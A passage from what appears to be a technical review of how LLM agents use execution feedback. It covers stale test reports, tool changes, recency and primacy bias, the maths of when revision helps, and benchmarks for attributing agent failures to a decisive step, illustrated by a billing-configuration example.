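| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 45% |

Larger models generally answered more questions correctly, but failures reduced their accuracy too, and resilience did not improve with size. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the main tests did not include models trained to reason at length.

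In 53% to 66% of the unsuccessful runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results, and in another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent did not use it. The results do not show that the models repeated the disabled call. When the prompt listed only the three functions needed for the two solutions, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy after a failure, so it could evidently act on the error message when the alternative was easy to find.

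Some agents also failed to recognise when no alternative existed. When only unsuitable functions were available, Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, while Qwen 2.5 tended to keep trying. A loop detector that looks for identical calls would miss an agent that tries a different unsuitable function each time.

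## When test output no longer describes the current code

An agent that acts on stale evidence, such as a test result saved before the code was fixed, can appear to over-weight the latest message. Telling the agent to give that message less weight would be the wrong remedy, because it would then also neglect current reports.

Old file contents can mislead an agent in the same way. *CORVUS* (2026) describes how an agent that read a file before an edit may later refer to names or line numbers that no longer exist. It proposes a harness that fetches the current contents of all relevant files before each step.

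### Identical programs with different reports

Gao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B revise 30 short Python programs three times each, even when a program was already correct. With up-to-date test reports, 82.0% of runs had a correct program after one revision. After two, only 67.3% did, although 84.7% had produced one at some point.

These runs cannot show how reports affect correct programs, because the reports also influenced which programs became correct. For their main experiment, the researchers therefore froze one wrong and one correct version of each of 27 programs. In each run, the model received a frozen version with a report and could revise the program once or return it unchanged. Runs that started from the same version differed only in the report. Each condition had 135 runs, five per program.

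A full report, which the paper calls a trace, gave the result, the number of tests passed and up to three failures. The outdated report had the same format but came from the incorrect version of the program. The model received it with the correct version, as if the report were current. Another condition replaced the report with neutral text of the same length. The table shows how many of the 135 incorrect programs each model repaired and how many of the 135 correct ones it broke.

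| What the model received | 7B repaired | 7B broke | 14B repaired | 14B broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail only | 105 | 0 | 115 | 4 |
| Current full report | 113 | 5 | 120 | 4 |
| No report | 97 | 0 | 126 | 10 |
| Neutral text | 105 | 2 | 119 | 17 |
| Outdated full report | not tested | 12 | not tested | 34 |

Qwen2.5-14B broke 34 correct programs when given outdated test reports and 4 when given current ones, a difference of 22.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 37.0). This was the only one of twelve planned comparisons to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

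The outdated content probably does not explain the whole difference. The same model broke 17 programs when it received neutral text, and the gap between this and the 34 it broke with outdated reports was not significant after the correction. It changed the code in 82% of runs with outdated reports, 78% with neutral text, and only 47% with current reports. A current report that the tests pass seems to discourage unnecessary edits, which would explain part of the difference between outdated and current reports.

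The 7B model broke a correct program in 12 runs with outdated reports and in 5 runs with current ones, a difference that could be due to chance. All of these runs involved the same four programs. In the 5 with current reports, the model returned only a statement that it was done, with no code, which counted as breaking the program.

One of the four programs encodes text with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The wrong version shifted letters by 12 places instead of 4, so "a" became "m" instead of "e". Given the correct version and the old report, the 7B model changed the shift from 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The current code already produced the expected outputs listed in the report, which were right, so working through one example would have shown that the report was out of date. The 14B model did not make this mistake, but outdated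 reports led it to break 12 of the 27 programs at least once.

An outdated report at the start of the transcript can also mislead an agent. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from real projects after applying the correct fix to the code. The five models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, still changed the program in 35% to 65% of cases. None of these edits was necessary, though some may have been harmless. The experiment does not test for recency bias, since the researchers never varied the report's position.

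When GPT-5.4 mini was told to reproduce the bug first and leave the code alone if the bug was gone, it correctly changed nothing in 88.5% of runs, up from 60.5%. Telling it only to reproduce the bug before addressing it lowered that share to 47.5%. But when an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug properly, the fuller instruction increased the share of runs in which the model wrongly changed nothing from 77.3% to 93.6%.

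### When another revision is likely to do harm

Even with current reports, a revision can break a correct program, so more revisions are not always better. Let q be the chance that the current program is correct, α the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. The expected change in the chance of a correct program is then

(1 − q)α − qβ

The first term is the gain from repairs and the second is the loss from breakages. They are equal when α = q(α + β), so Gao and colleagues conclude that another revision does harm on average when

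q > α / (α + β)

For the 14B model, β was about 0.03 (4/135) with current reports and about 0.25 (34/135) with outdated ones. The experiment paired outdated reports only with correct programs, so it did not measure α for outdated reports. If α is 0.30 in both cases, the threshold is about 0.91 with current reports and 0.54 with outdated ones.

Suppose 80 of 100 programs are correct. With current reports, one more revision would repair 6 of the 20 wrong programs and break about 2 of the correct ones. With outdated reports, it would also repair 6 but break about 20.

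The assumed repair rate is much lower than the one in the experiment, where the 14B model repaired 120 of 135 wrong programs when given current reports. That rate would put the threshold at 0.97. But the programs were short, and the researchers included only those that the 7B model had repaired at least once, so a lower rate is more realistic for hard bugs.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derived the same rule and applied it to any step that revises an answer. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems on its own. After seeing worked solutions by another model, Mistral, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, revision improves accuracy only when the starting accuracy is below 59%. Llama started above that threshold, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%.

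The rule is strictest for models that are already accurate. If a model starts at 95% accuracy, revision lowers its accuracy when it breaks more than one in 19 correct answers, even if it fixes every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

An agent rarely knows q, and average rates can be misleading. Reitich found that rates measured on one mix of easy and hard problems could give poor predictions for another. The rule also assumes a breakage is permanent. A harness that detects a breakage and restores the earlier version can lower β without improving the model.

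### Matching each report to the code it tested

Gao and colleagues propose that the harness store hashes of the tested code and of the tests with every report. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. Before the agent can act on a report, the harness compares the stored code hash with a hash of the current code. If they differ, the harness reruns the tests, leaves the code unchanged, or passes the problem on to someone else.

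The harness also keeps the last version that passed its checks. Only a complete patch can replace the current code, so a reply containing only "done" cannot erase a working program. Every outdated report in the main experiment would have failed the hash comparison, which would have prevented all 12 breakages by the 7B model and all 34 by the 14B model.

The researchers tested these safeguards with the 7B model in 540 new runs of up to three steps each. The guarded harness also ran extra tests before accepting a patch, while the ordinary harness accepted any patch it could read. The model broke 13 of 135 correct programs with the ordinary harness and none with the guarded one. But it also repaired fewer wrong programs with the guarded harness, 93 of 135 compared with 100.

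This is weak evidence for either a benefit or a harm. All 13 breakages came from three programs, and the difference could be due to chance. Runs that ended with the harness accepting a correct program fell from 219 to 211 out of 270, and the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than five percentage points, the limit they had set in advance. They tested the safeguards together, so the hashes may not have caused the lost repairs.

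Experiments on larger programs were even less conclusive. Gao and colleagues tested four models on 24 historical bugs from nine Python projects and ran each model 288 times. Half of the runs used reports that were one step out of date, and half used the safeguards. They found no statistically significant effect, but the four models produced an accepted fix in only 5, 12, 6 and 4 runs, respectively. Most of the other runs reached the action limit first. With so few accepted fixes, the experiments could easily have missed a real effect.

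A developer also has to decide how much code the hash should cover. In the billing incident, a test of the invoice formatter might depend on the configuration loader. If the hash covered only the formatter, an old result would still look current after a change to the loader. Hashing the whole repository avoids this, but then any edit makes every earlier result look out of date.

In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) detect outdated test results by hashing the tested module together with everything it imports, directly or indirectly. On five public repositories, this required rechecking 7.9% to 81.9% of results after a change. Hashing each module alone missed 23% to 68% of the results that needed rechecking. Because the method follows import statements, it could still miss a change to a file that the program reads while running, such as billing.toml. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*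 (2026) notes that a commit identifier, which marks a saved version of a repository, does not cover edits the agent has made since the last commit.

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode at a design-software company in which a new commit invalidated an earlier approval and its test results, and the workflow blocked their reuse. This shows that such a check can work in commercial use, but not how often it helps.

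A matching hash also does not prove that any tests ran. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a real project's instructions, which included a test command for a folder that had since moved. In 19 of 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. The agent had often passed the test command's output to a second program, which made the shell report success. It usually recovered within a few calls, and it fixed the bug in nearly all runs. Recording how many tests ran, as Tiwari and colleagues do, would catch this problem sooner.

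### Tools that stop working

Agents also make the opposite mistake and rely on old information when newer information is available.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, had agents arrange meetings over 90 turns using three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked at a time. The working group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65, and the only sign of a change was that calls to the old tools began to fail. Some runs added a prompt instructing the agent to follow the latest feedback by reusing whatever had just worked and switching groups after a failure.

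| Model | Tasks completed after a switch to an unused group | Accuracy, normal prompt | Accuracy, extra prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The first column of figures comes from runs with the normal prompt. Accuracy is the share of calls that went to the working group in each period after a scheduled switch point, multiplied across the periods. GPT-5.5 scored low even though it completed most tasks, because it often called several groups in the same turn. Even when the working group stayed the same, only about half of GPT-5.5's calls went to that group.

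DeepSeek's failures were more serious. In one run, it chose a group at the start and kept using it after two switches. When its calls failed, it wrote "All failed" and drafted an invitation with times it had taken from a time-zone tool.

The extra prompt helped both models adapt better. After a switch to an unused group, it reduced the share of turns with no call to the working group from 18% to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 36% to zero for DeepSeek. GPT-5.5's accuracy score is weaker evidence, because the prompt also told agents not to mix groups, which would raise the score even if the model adapted no better. Clearer error messages seemed to help less. In a handful of runs, the failed tools returned a message that they were temporarily unavailable, and accuracy hardly changed.

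Following the latest result is a good rule in this test because a group that works keeps working until the next switch, but it would be a poor one for a test that fails intermittently.

### Tools that change without an error

A change to a tool is harder to notice if the old way of calling it still appears to work. In *Experience Rot* (2026), Xu, Yin and colleagues had six models use simple calendar, task and mail services. In one case, the name of the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar still accepted calls with the old name but saved the event without any participants.

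Before the test, each agent did a similar task with the current version of the service, did one with an outdated version, or did no task. Some changes between versions affected only the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. When the documentation did not explain the number, agents succeeded in 63% of tasks if they had done no earlier task, 100% if they had used the current version and 23% if they had used the outdated one.

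Agents with outdated experience also did badly when the documentation was complete. They succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, compared with 88% to 100% for agents with no earlier task. The 49% is for changes visible in the tool definition the agent had received. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before their first attempt to change anything. Success fell with more practice, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

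The researchers tried several additions to the prompt for agents with outdated experience:

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Notice that the service had changed | 50% | not tested |
| System prompt says to read the documentation first | 29% | not tested |
| Same instruction beside the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the saved result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

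When the documentation was incomplete, reading back the result was the only remedy that helped much, but agents that did this made more than twice as many model calls as agents whose experience was current. The instruction to read the documentation worked far better next to the request than in the system prompt. Its position could explain the difference, but so could the fact that it was now in a user message.

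The agent may have copied the outdated call partly because it was recent in the transcript, much as agents repeat failed calls. The earlier task came just before the new request, while chat formats usually put tool definitions near the start. The outdated calls therefore do not show a simple preference for old text either.

### Current facts that agents do not use

An agent may also have the current fact in its transcript but still act on an older one. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents facts in one session, changed them in a later one, and then set a task that required the latest value. For example, a customer might agree to one refund amount and later renegotiate it. Some agents used a memory that searched past sessions for relevant text. It often returned the old and new values together, without dates.

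With GPT-4.1 mini, the current value was in the retrieved text in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The count of 30 may be slightly low because the automatic check sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted. Memories that replaced the old value or rewrote a summary after each session worked better than search. Across three models, their success ranged from 70% to 100%, compared with 30% to 95% for search.

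GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 95% to 100% of these tasks when it received the full record of past sessions in order, so it could use the newest value when the order showed which one that was. Labelling retrieved facts with dates might help for the same reason, though the researchers did not test this. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same weakness on the customer-support tasks, where it succeeded 75% of the time using search and 100% using either of the memories that kept only the current value.

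Sometimes an agent chooses the older source because it has more authority. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 projects in which the instruction file asked for one coding convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, so it had not overlooked the code. Adding an instruction to follow the existing code when the two disagreed raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

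Xu and Wu treat the file as out of date, but an agent could reasonably have read it as a new convention the team wanted to adopt. In the refund tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time even with the full record, because it sometimes quoted the remembered amounts and then asked for a supervisor's approval. Mishra and Mishra point out that this caution may be right when the only evidence for a new refund amount is the customer's word.

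## Finding the component that caused a failure

An agent can repair the wrong component even when its transcript is complete and current. In the billing incident, the agent edited the invoice formatter, where the symptom appeared, but the likely root cause was a missing setting that made the configuration loader fall back to dollars.

Some failures also have a point of no return, after which nobody can undo the damage. The billing program had written only drafts, so adding the missing setting and rerunning the job would still have corrected the invoices. Emailing them to customers would have been the point of no return, and that could have happened before anyone ran a test.

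### How long a mistake stays hidden

An agent's own mistakes also tend to show up late. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao and colleagues measured this delay in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. The runs came from seven models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses.

| Event | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Point of no return | about 12 |
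| First visible sign of failure | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The median gap within a run between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, so a typical agent did not have five steps in which to recover. There was no gap in 39% of the runs, while in about 20% the agent could still have recovered more than ten steps after the error.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything. Seeing no output, the agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23, when git correctly reported that the agent was not in a repository, 21 steps after the failed command.

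In this study, a point of no return means that the annotators, looking back over the run, saw no later recovery. Recovery may still have been possible. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then checked every failed run. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but both started from the same draft, which may have raised their agreement.

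Misread feedback was seldom the decisive error. The annotators attributed 4.4% of decisive errors to a misread output or error message and 4.1% to carrying on despite contrary evidence, compared with 30.7% to unverified assumptions and 24.0% to missing knowledge. But the categories overlap. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the message "sudo: not found", which means a program for running commands as administrator isn't installed. It concluded that it lacked permission and set up the directory in the wrong place. The annotators counted this as a false assumption, but it could equally count as a misread message.

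In 24% of the failed runs, the agent misdiagnosed the failure and spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after the point of no return.

### Ranking suspect methods

One way to look for a faulty component is to give a model the failing test and a list of candidates. Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Order Matters!*, tested this on 501 bugs from Java projects and 207 from Python projects. The prompt contained the failing test, a shortened traceback and the methods (named routines) that the test had run. They asked the model to rank the ten methods most likely to contain the bug.

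In the best order, the faulty method came first and the others followed in the order of the program's calls. The worst order was the exact reverse. The researchers measured the orders in between with Kendall's tau,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of methods that stand in the same order as in the best list, and D is the number that have swapped. At τ = 0.5, three quarters of the pairs keep their order. The table shows how GPT-4o mini did on the Java bugs.

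| Order of the list | Faulty method ranked first | Faulty method in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty method first (τ = 1) | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Mild shuffle (τ = 0.5) | 26.1% | 38.6% |
| Random (τ = 0) | about 21% | 33% |
| Faulty method last (τ = −1) | 19.4% | 26.3% |

This is primacy bias, and it comes almost entirely from an advantage for methods at the top of the list. Putting the faulty method first raised accuracy by about 36 percentage points over a random order, while putting it last lowered accuracy by only about two. Since nobody knows in advance which method is faulty, the 21% accuracy with a random order is a better estimate of how well the model finds bugs than the 57% with the faulty method first.

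The effect occurs even in short prompts. In the shortest quarter, which listed six methods on average, accuracy fell from 79% to 44%. The effect also does not seem to come from models remembering these well-known bugs. In batches of 50 methods, the gap was 22 points with the original names and 20 points after the researchers renamed all the methods.

On the Python bugs, accuracy fell from about 33% to 2.6%. The paper's abstract gives 38% for the better order, but the introduction and results give 33%, and no table lists the figure. DeepSeek-Chat showed a similar pattern in both languages. Both models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

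Splitting the list into batches reduced the gap. Each prompt contained the next batch and the ranking so far, which the model then updated. These are the results for the Java bugs:

| Methods per batch | Faulty method first | Faulty method last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5% | 33.9% | 21.6 points |
| 30 | 52.1% | 34.9% | 17.2 points |
| 20 | 49.3% | 37.1% | 12.2 points |
| 10 | 43.3% | 42.1% | 1.2 points |

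Reducing the batch size from 50 methods to 10 lowered accuracy by 12 points when the faulty method came first and raised it by 8 points when it came last. The gap between the two orders narrowed, but mostly because the better order got worse. Smaller batches are still worthwhile for a developer who can't tell where in the list the fault is.

With batches of ten, the results slightly favored methods that came last. The faulty method was among the top ten in 72.3% of cases when it came last and 67.5% when it came first. A method in the first batch can drop in the ranking at every later update, whereas the model has just read the last batch. Feeding a list to a model in successive messages may therefore replace a strong primacy bias with a mild recency bias.

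Conventional tools can supply a better order. A simple one, Ochiai, scores each piece of code by counting tests:

score = f / √((f + n)(f + p))

Ochiai scores each method using the number of failing tests that run it, the number of failing tests that don't, and the number of passing tests that do. When GPT-4o mini read the methods in Ochiai's order, it ranked the faulty one first for 33% of the Java bugs, compared with 20% for Ochiai alone. But DepGraph, a neural network trained to locate faults, ranked the faulty method first for 60% of the bugs by itself and only 48% when GPT-4o mini re-ranked its list.

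Counting tests can also rank the component that shows the symptom above the one that caused it. Suppose one failing test in the billing program runs both the loader and the formatter, while eight passing tests run the loader and three run the formatter. The loader scores 1/√9 = 0.33 and the formatter 1/√4 = 0.50. Shared code like a configuration loader runs in many passing tests, which lowers its score even when it is at fault.

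### The Who&When benchmark

Failure attribution in agent runs means identifying the step, and often the agent, that made the run fail. The usual benchmark is Who&When, from 2025, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The 126 runs by algorithm-designed teams average 8.7 steps, and the 58 by human-designed teams average 51.6. Each run has one label for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

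The best methods in the original paper identified the step that caused the failure in 25.4% of the algorithm-generated runs and 8.6% of the hand-crafted ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows that always choosing the second step, without reading the run, does about as well on the algorithm-generated runs, at about 26%.

Later systems do much better. The table includes RAFFLES, whose published scores Naagarajan and Streif list. It also includes a method from *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), run with two models.

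| Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the original paper, 2025 | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| Best fixed step number, no reading | 26.0% | 13.4% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.6% | 25.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Kimi K3 | 39.7% | 31.0% |

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method with the highest score for the two sets together, 52.7%. RAFFLES's published scores work out at 44% on the same basis. The comparison is rough because the systems use different underlying models and only some of them receive the correct answer to the task. The choice of model also affects accuracy, but not in a consistent way. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on the short runs and Kimi K3 on the long ones, and Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy at finding the cause of a failure.

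Failures in long runs are still hard to trace. Deng and colleagues' method was right in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps, which is about the length of an ordinary coding job.

The differences between methods are smaller for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway. With GLM-5.2, a single prompt containing the whole run had an accuracy of 17.9% for the exact step and 68.5% for coming within three steps of it. Deng and colleagues' method scored 52.7% and 71.7%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single prompt was slightly ahead on the within-three-steps measure. Most runs have fewer than ten steps, so coming within three is not hard, and these results are weak evidence about long runs.

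### When the last step is the labelled cause

Naagarajan and Streif also tested attribution on τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer. They asked GPT-4o to name the decisive step in 39 failed airline runs by Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o chose the labelled step in all seven runs of five steps or fewer, but in only six of the 32 longer runs. In 18 of the longer runs, it chose one of the first two steps, although the labelled step was usually near the end.

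A rule that always blamed the last step was right in 67% of the 39 runs, about twice GPT-4o's rate. For failed runs by the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it was right 88% of the time with airline customers and 96% with shop customers. A judge with the most extreme recency bias possible would therefore have scored very well on this benchmark.

Much of this comes from how the decisive steps were labeled. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each run up to a given point, applied the correct actions from there, and checked whether the database could still reach the right final state. The decisive step was the first one after which it could not. But most of these agents stopped while the task was still possible, often by passing the customer to a human. For those runs, the convention was to label the step where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end.

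Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). On a set of 38 confirmed cases, the best rule based on position alone was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing.

GPT-4o's early choices are therefore poor evidence of primacy bias. The prompt asked for the decisive step without explaining the convention, and an early misunderstanding is a sensible answer when an agent later gives up because of it. To measure how much the definition mattered, the researchers gave another judge, Mistral Small 24B, the same runs with and without the convention:

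| Failed airline runs | Convention not stated | Convention stated | Always the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 85% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 31% | 67% |

Stating the convention closed nearly the whole gap for the 8B agent but about two fifths of it for the 70B agent, so the judge must also have had some other difficulty with the 70B runs. Single-step runs inflate every method's score on the 8B agent. They make up 14 of its 34 runs, and any answer is correct for them, so every method scores at least 41%.

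The share of failures with a point after which the task could no longer be completed varies widely. It was 2% for Llama 3.1 8B serving shop customers and 87% for GPT-4.1 in a newer set of telephone-support tasks. The share also depends on how the tester decides whether a task is still possible. For a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs, 7.6% of failed runs became irrecoverable when judged by whether the reference repair still made the program pass, and 52.4% when judged only by whether the repair could still be applied to the files.

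Anyone who measures attribution should therefore publish the definition of the label and the score of the best rule that picks a step without reading the log. Several newer systems do beat such rules on Who&When. Naagarajan and Streif checked ten published results, and six were clearly better than the best of three simple rules (always choosing the first, middle or last step).

### Tracing dependencies between steps

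Tracing a symptom back to its cause requires knowing which steps used the results of which others. Deng and colleagues work this out in stages. A model first infers how the agents exchange requests and results, and a program uses those rules to link steps. The model then adds links wherever a later step used something from an earlier one. Next, it searches the run for steps that might break the task's requirements, and traces where each suspect step got its information and what later steps did with it. Finally, the model is prompted to compare the suspect steps and decide which correction would have turned the failure into success.

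In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten rankings. They retrieved a table at step 12, compared the rankings at step 16, and answered five instead of six at step 19. The table was correct and included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the agent left it out at step 16. The benchmark also labels step 16 as the error.

The links themselves seem to matter. When Deng and colleagues removed them from the final prompt but kept the same suspects and their evidence, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. It fell to 44.6% when they kept the links but stopped splitting long runs into segments.

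*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) finds the links between steps without a model, which takes less compute. It starts from the final result and works backwards, following handovers between agents and numbers, identifiers and phrases that recur in several steps. It then puts only the connected steps into a single prompt. On Who&When and on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps, it beat the most accurate of ten other methods by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. The ten did not include Deng and colleagues' method.

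Matching text would not have connected the log line to the assertion in the billing incident, because the log contains "USD" and the assertion contains "$1,250.00". A model could recognise that both refer to dollars, but it could also invent a connection.

### Reading the record again

In a very long record, a judge may settle on a plausible cause before reading the relevant part. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, gave a judge tools for opening the files of a failed run. After it answered, they used three further turns to tell it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet examined. In a control condition, they only asked it to reconsider. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are comparable only within a row because the benchmarks use different measures.

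| Records (median length) | Judge | First answer | After reconsidering | After searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix (286,000 tokens) | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| TRAIL (100,000 tokens) | Opus 4.8 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TRAIL | GPT-5.5 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated (2,400 tokens) | Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
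| Who&When, algorithm-generated | GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

Searching helped on long records but hurt on short ones. The judge can read all of a short record the first time, so asking it again pushes it to change its answer without giving it new evidence. On TRAIL, searching was also a better use of money than collecting several independent answers. The majority of four independent answers from Opus 4.8 scored 0.430, which was worse than its single first answer and cost nearly twice as much as searching.

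These results call for caution because MegaRCA-Mix has only 50 failures, and GPT-5.5 gained just as much there from being asked to reconsider. For Opus 4.8, the benefit disappeared in the longest third of the MegaRCA-Mix records, where a better search would be most useful. The instructions also told the judge to look for unread evidence in general, not specifically in earlier steps.

The cause may lie outside the agent. In some of the 50 failures, the benchmark was at fault, for example because the grader tested something that was not in the instructions. Opus 4.8 identified 5% of these cases in its first answers and 50% after one further turn, with no false alarms after that turn.

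MegaRCA-Mix draws on 19 benchmarks, including OpenRCA, where an agent has to find the cause of a fault in a running service from its logs, metrics and traces. A failed run on such a task has two root causes, one in the service and one in the agent's diagnosis. Raj and colleagues labelled the cause of the agent's failure and pooled the scores from all the benchmarks, so their results don't show how often models blame the wrong component of a cloud service. Accuracy on Who&When doesn't show this either, because naming a step in a conversation is a different task from identifying a faulty server from its measurements.

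### Running the code again

Raj and colleagues' judges could read files but not run anything. Their diagnoses, like those from tracing dependencies, are guesses about what would have happened if a step had been different. One way to test such a guess is to change the step and run the agent again from there.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarts a failed coding run from successive points and lets the agent continue many times from each. The share of continuations that succeed gives the agent's chance of success at that point. The decisive step is where this chance drops most, and the point of no return is where it is effectively zero.

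In 47 failed runs, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, close to the 26% given by the medians in *Failure as a Process* (step 7 of 27). In the restarts, the point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step, and 30 or more steps after it in a quarter of the runs. The annotators in *Failure as a Process* found a median gap of only one step. The tasks and agents were different, but the method may also have contributed to the difference. Annotators see only the continuation that failed, which can make a run look lost sooner than it was.

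Restarts take a lot of compute. Restarting a 27-step run 32 times from every step would take 864 partial runs, though a search that skips steps needs fewer. Restarts also estimate low success rates imprecisely. If an agent would still succeed 5% of the time from some step, there is about a 19% chance that all 32 restarts would fail and the step would wrongly look like a point of no return.

A restart also tests something different from Naagarajan and Streif's replay. The replay applies the correct actions, so it shows whether the task can still be completed, while a restart shows whether this particular agent would complete it. An agent that has settled on a wrong diagnosis may no longer be able to recover, even though every file can still be repaired. In the billing incident, the formatter edit is easy to undo, so a replay would find no decisive step, but restarts might show that the agent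 rarely recovers after making the edit.

A small experiment is usually enough to locate a fault in a program. The agent can print the draft's currency just before the formatter receives it, or add the missing setting and rerun the job and the test. Either takes one or two tool calls, which is far less work than a long analysis of the transcript.

### When several causes are defensible

Even a perfect experiment may not single out one cause. The billing program would have worked if someone had set the currency, and nobody would have received a wrong invoice if the loader had stopped with an error instead of silently choosing dollars. Both the missing setting and the silent default can fairly be called the cause. Which answer is more useful depends on whether the reader maintains the configuration or the loader.

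A failed agent run often contains several errors, so a benchmark that accepts only one of them as the answer will mark some reasonable answers as wrong. In TRAIL, 81% of the 143 runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined contain more than one labelled error, with an average of four. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When made mostly by inserting known errors into runs, accepts several answers in some cases. Deng and colleagues' method scored 80.3% on a sample of 300 of its runs, but inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

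Jiang and colleagues designed their method to return a set of causes. It starts from a user's complaint and sorts earlier steps by whether they introduced the error, passed it on or merely displayed it. A model then proposes repairs, but the method never runs them. Instead, a program takes combinations of up to three repairs and removes the affected steps from a graph of the error's path. It gives priority to combinations that remove at least 80% of the strength of the connections to the complaint and that the model rates as sufficient.

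The test used 50 runs from telecommunications work in which annotators had marked one or more causes of failure. The method found 36% of the marked steps, compared with about 27% for a single prompt containing the whole run. But only 20% of the steps it named were marked causes, compared with 23% for the single prompt.

Trying repairs in combination is a good idea even for a developer who can run them. Suppose the billing program had a second fault, a formatter that printed a dollar sign whatever currency it received. Setting only the currency or repairing only the formatter would leave the test failing. An agent that tried one repair at a time and undid it after each failure would wrongly conclude that neither component was at fault.

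A passing test is not enough to identify the cause either. For the incident as first described, and assuming that the test uses a draft from the billing job, the possible repairs should have these effects:

| Change, made alone | Test | New drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Set the currency to euros | passes | in euros |
| Make the loader stop when no currency is set | stops with an error | none |
| Make the formatter always print a euro sign | passes | still in dollars |

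The test gives the same result whether the agent sets the currency or changes the formatter. The drafts show the difference, so the agent should check them before it accepts a repair. If more than one cause remains possible after the check, its report should list each with the change that would have prevented the failure. Here the sensible repair is to set the currency now and change the loader so that the next missing setting causes an error where it is missing.

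## How to write execution feedback for an agent

The test output in the billing incident contained the expected string and the returned string, but not the currency passed to the formatter. That value would have shown whether the formatter was at fault. Whoever builds the harness can add such a value, and also decides how to lay out the message, how much earlier output to keep and whether to repeat the goal.

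### More information or better formatting

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared four versions of the same feedback in TextWorld, a program that generates small text adventures. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands for a game with three rooms and four objects. If the game rejected a command, the model got feedback and wrote a new plan. It had four attempts in all.

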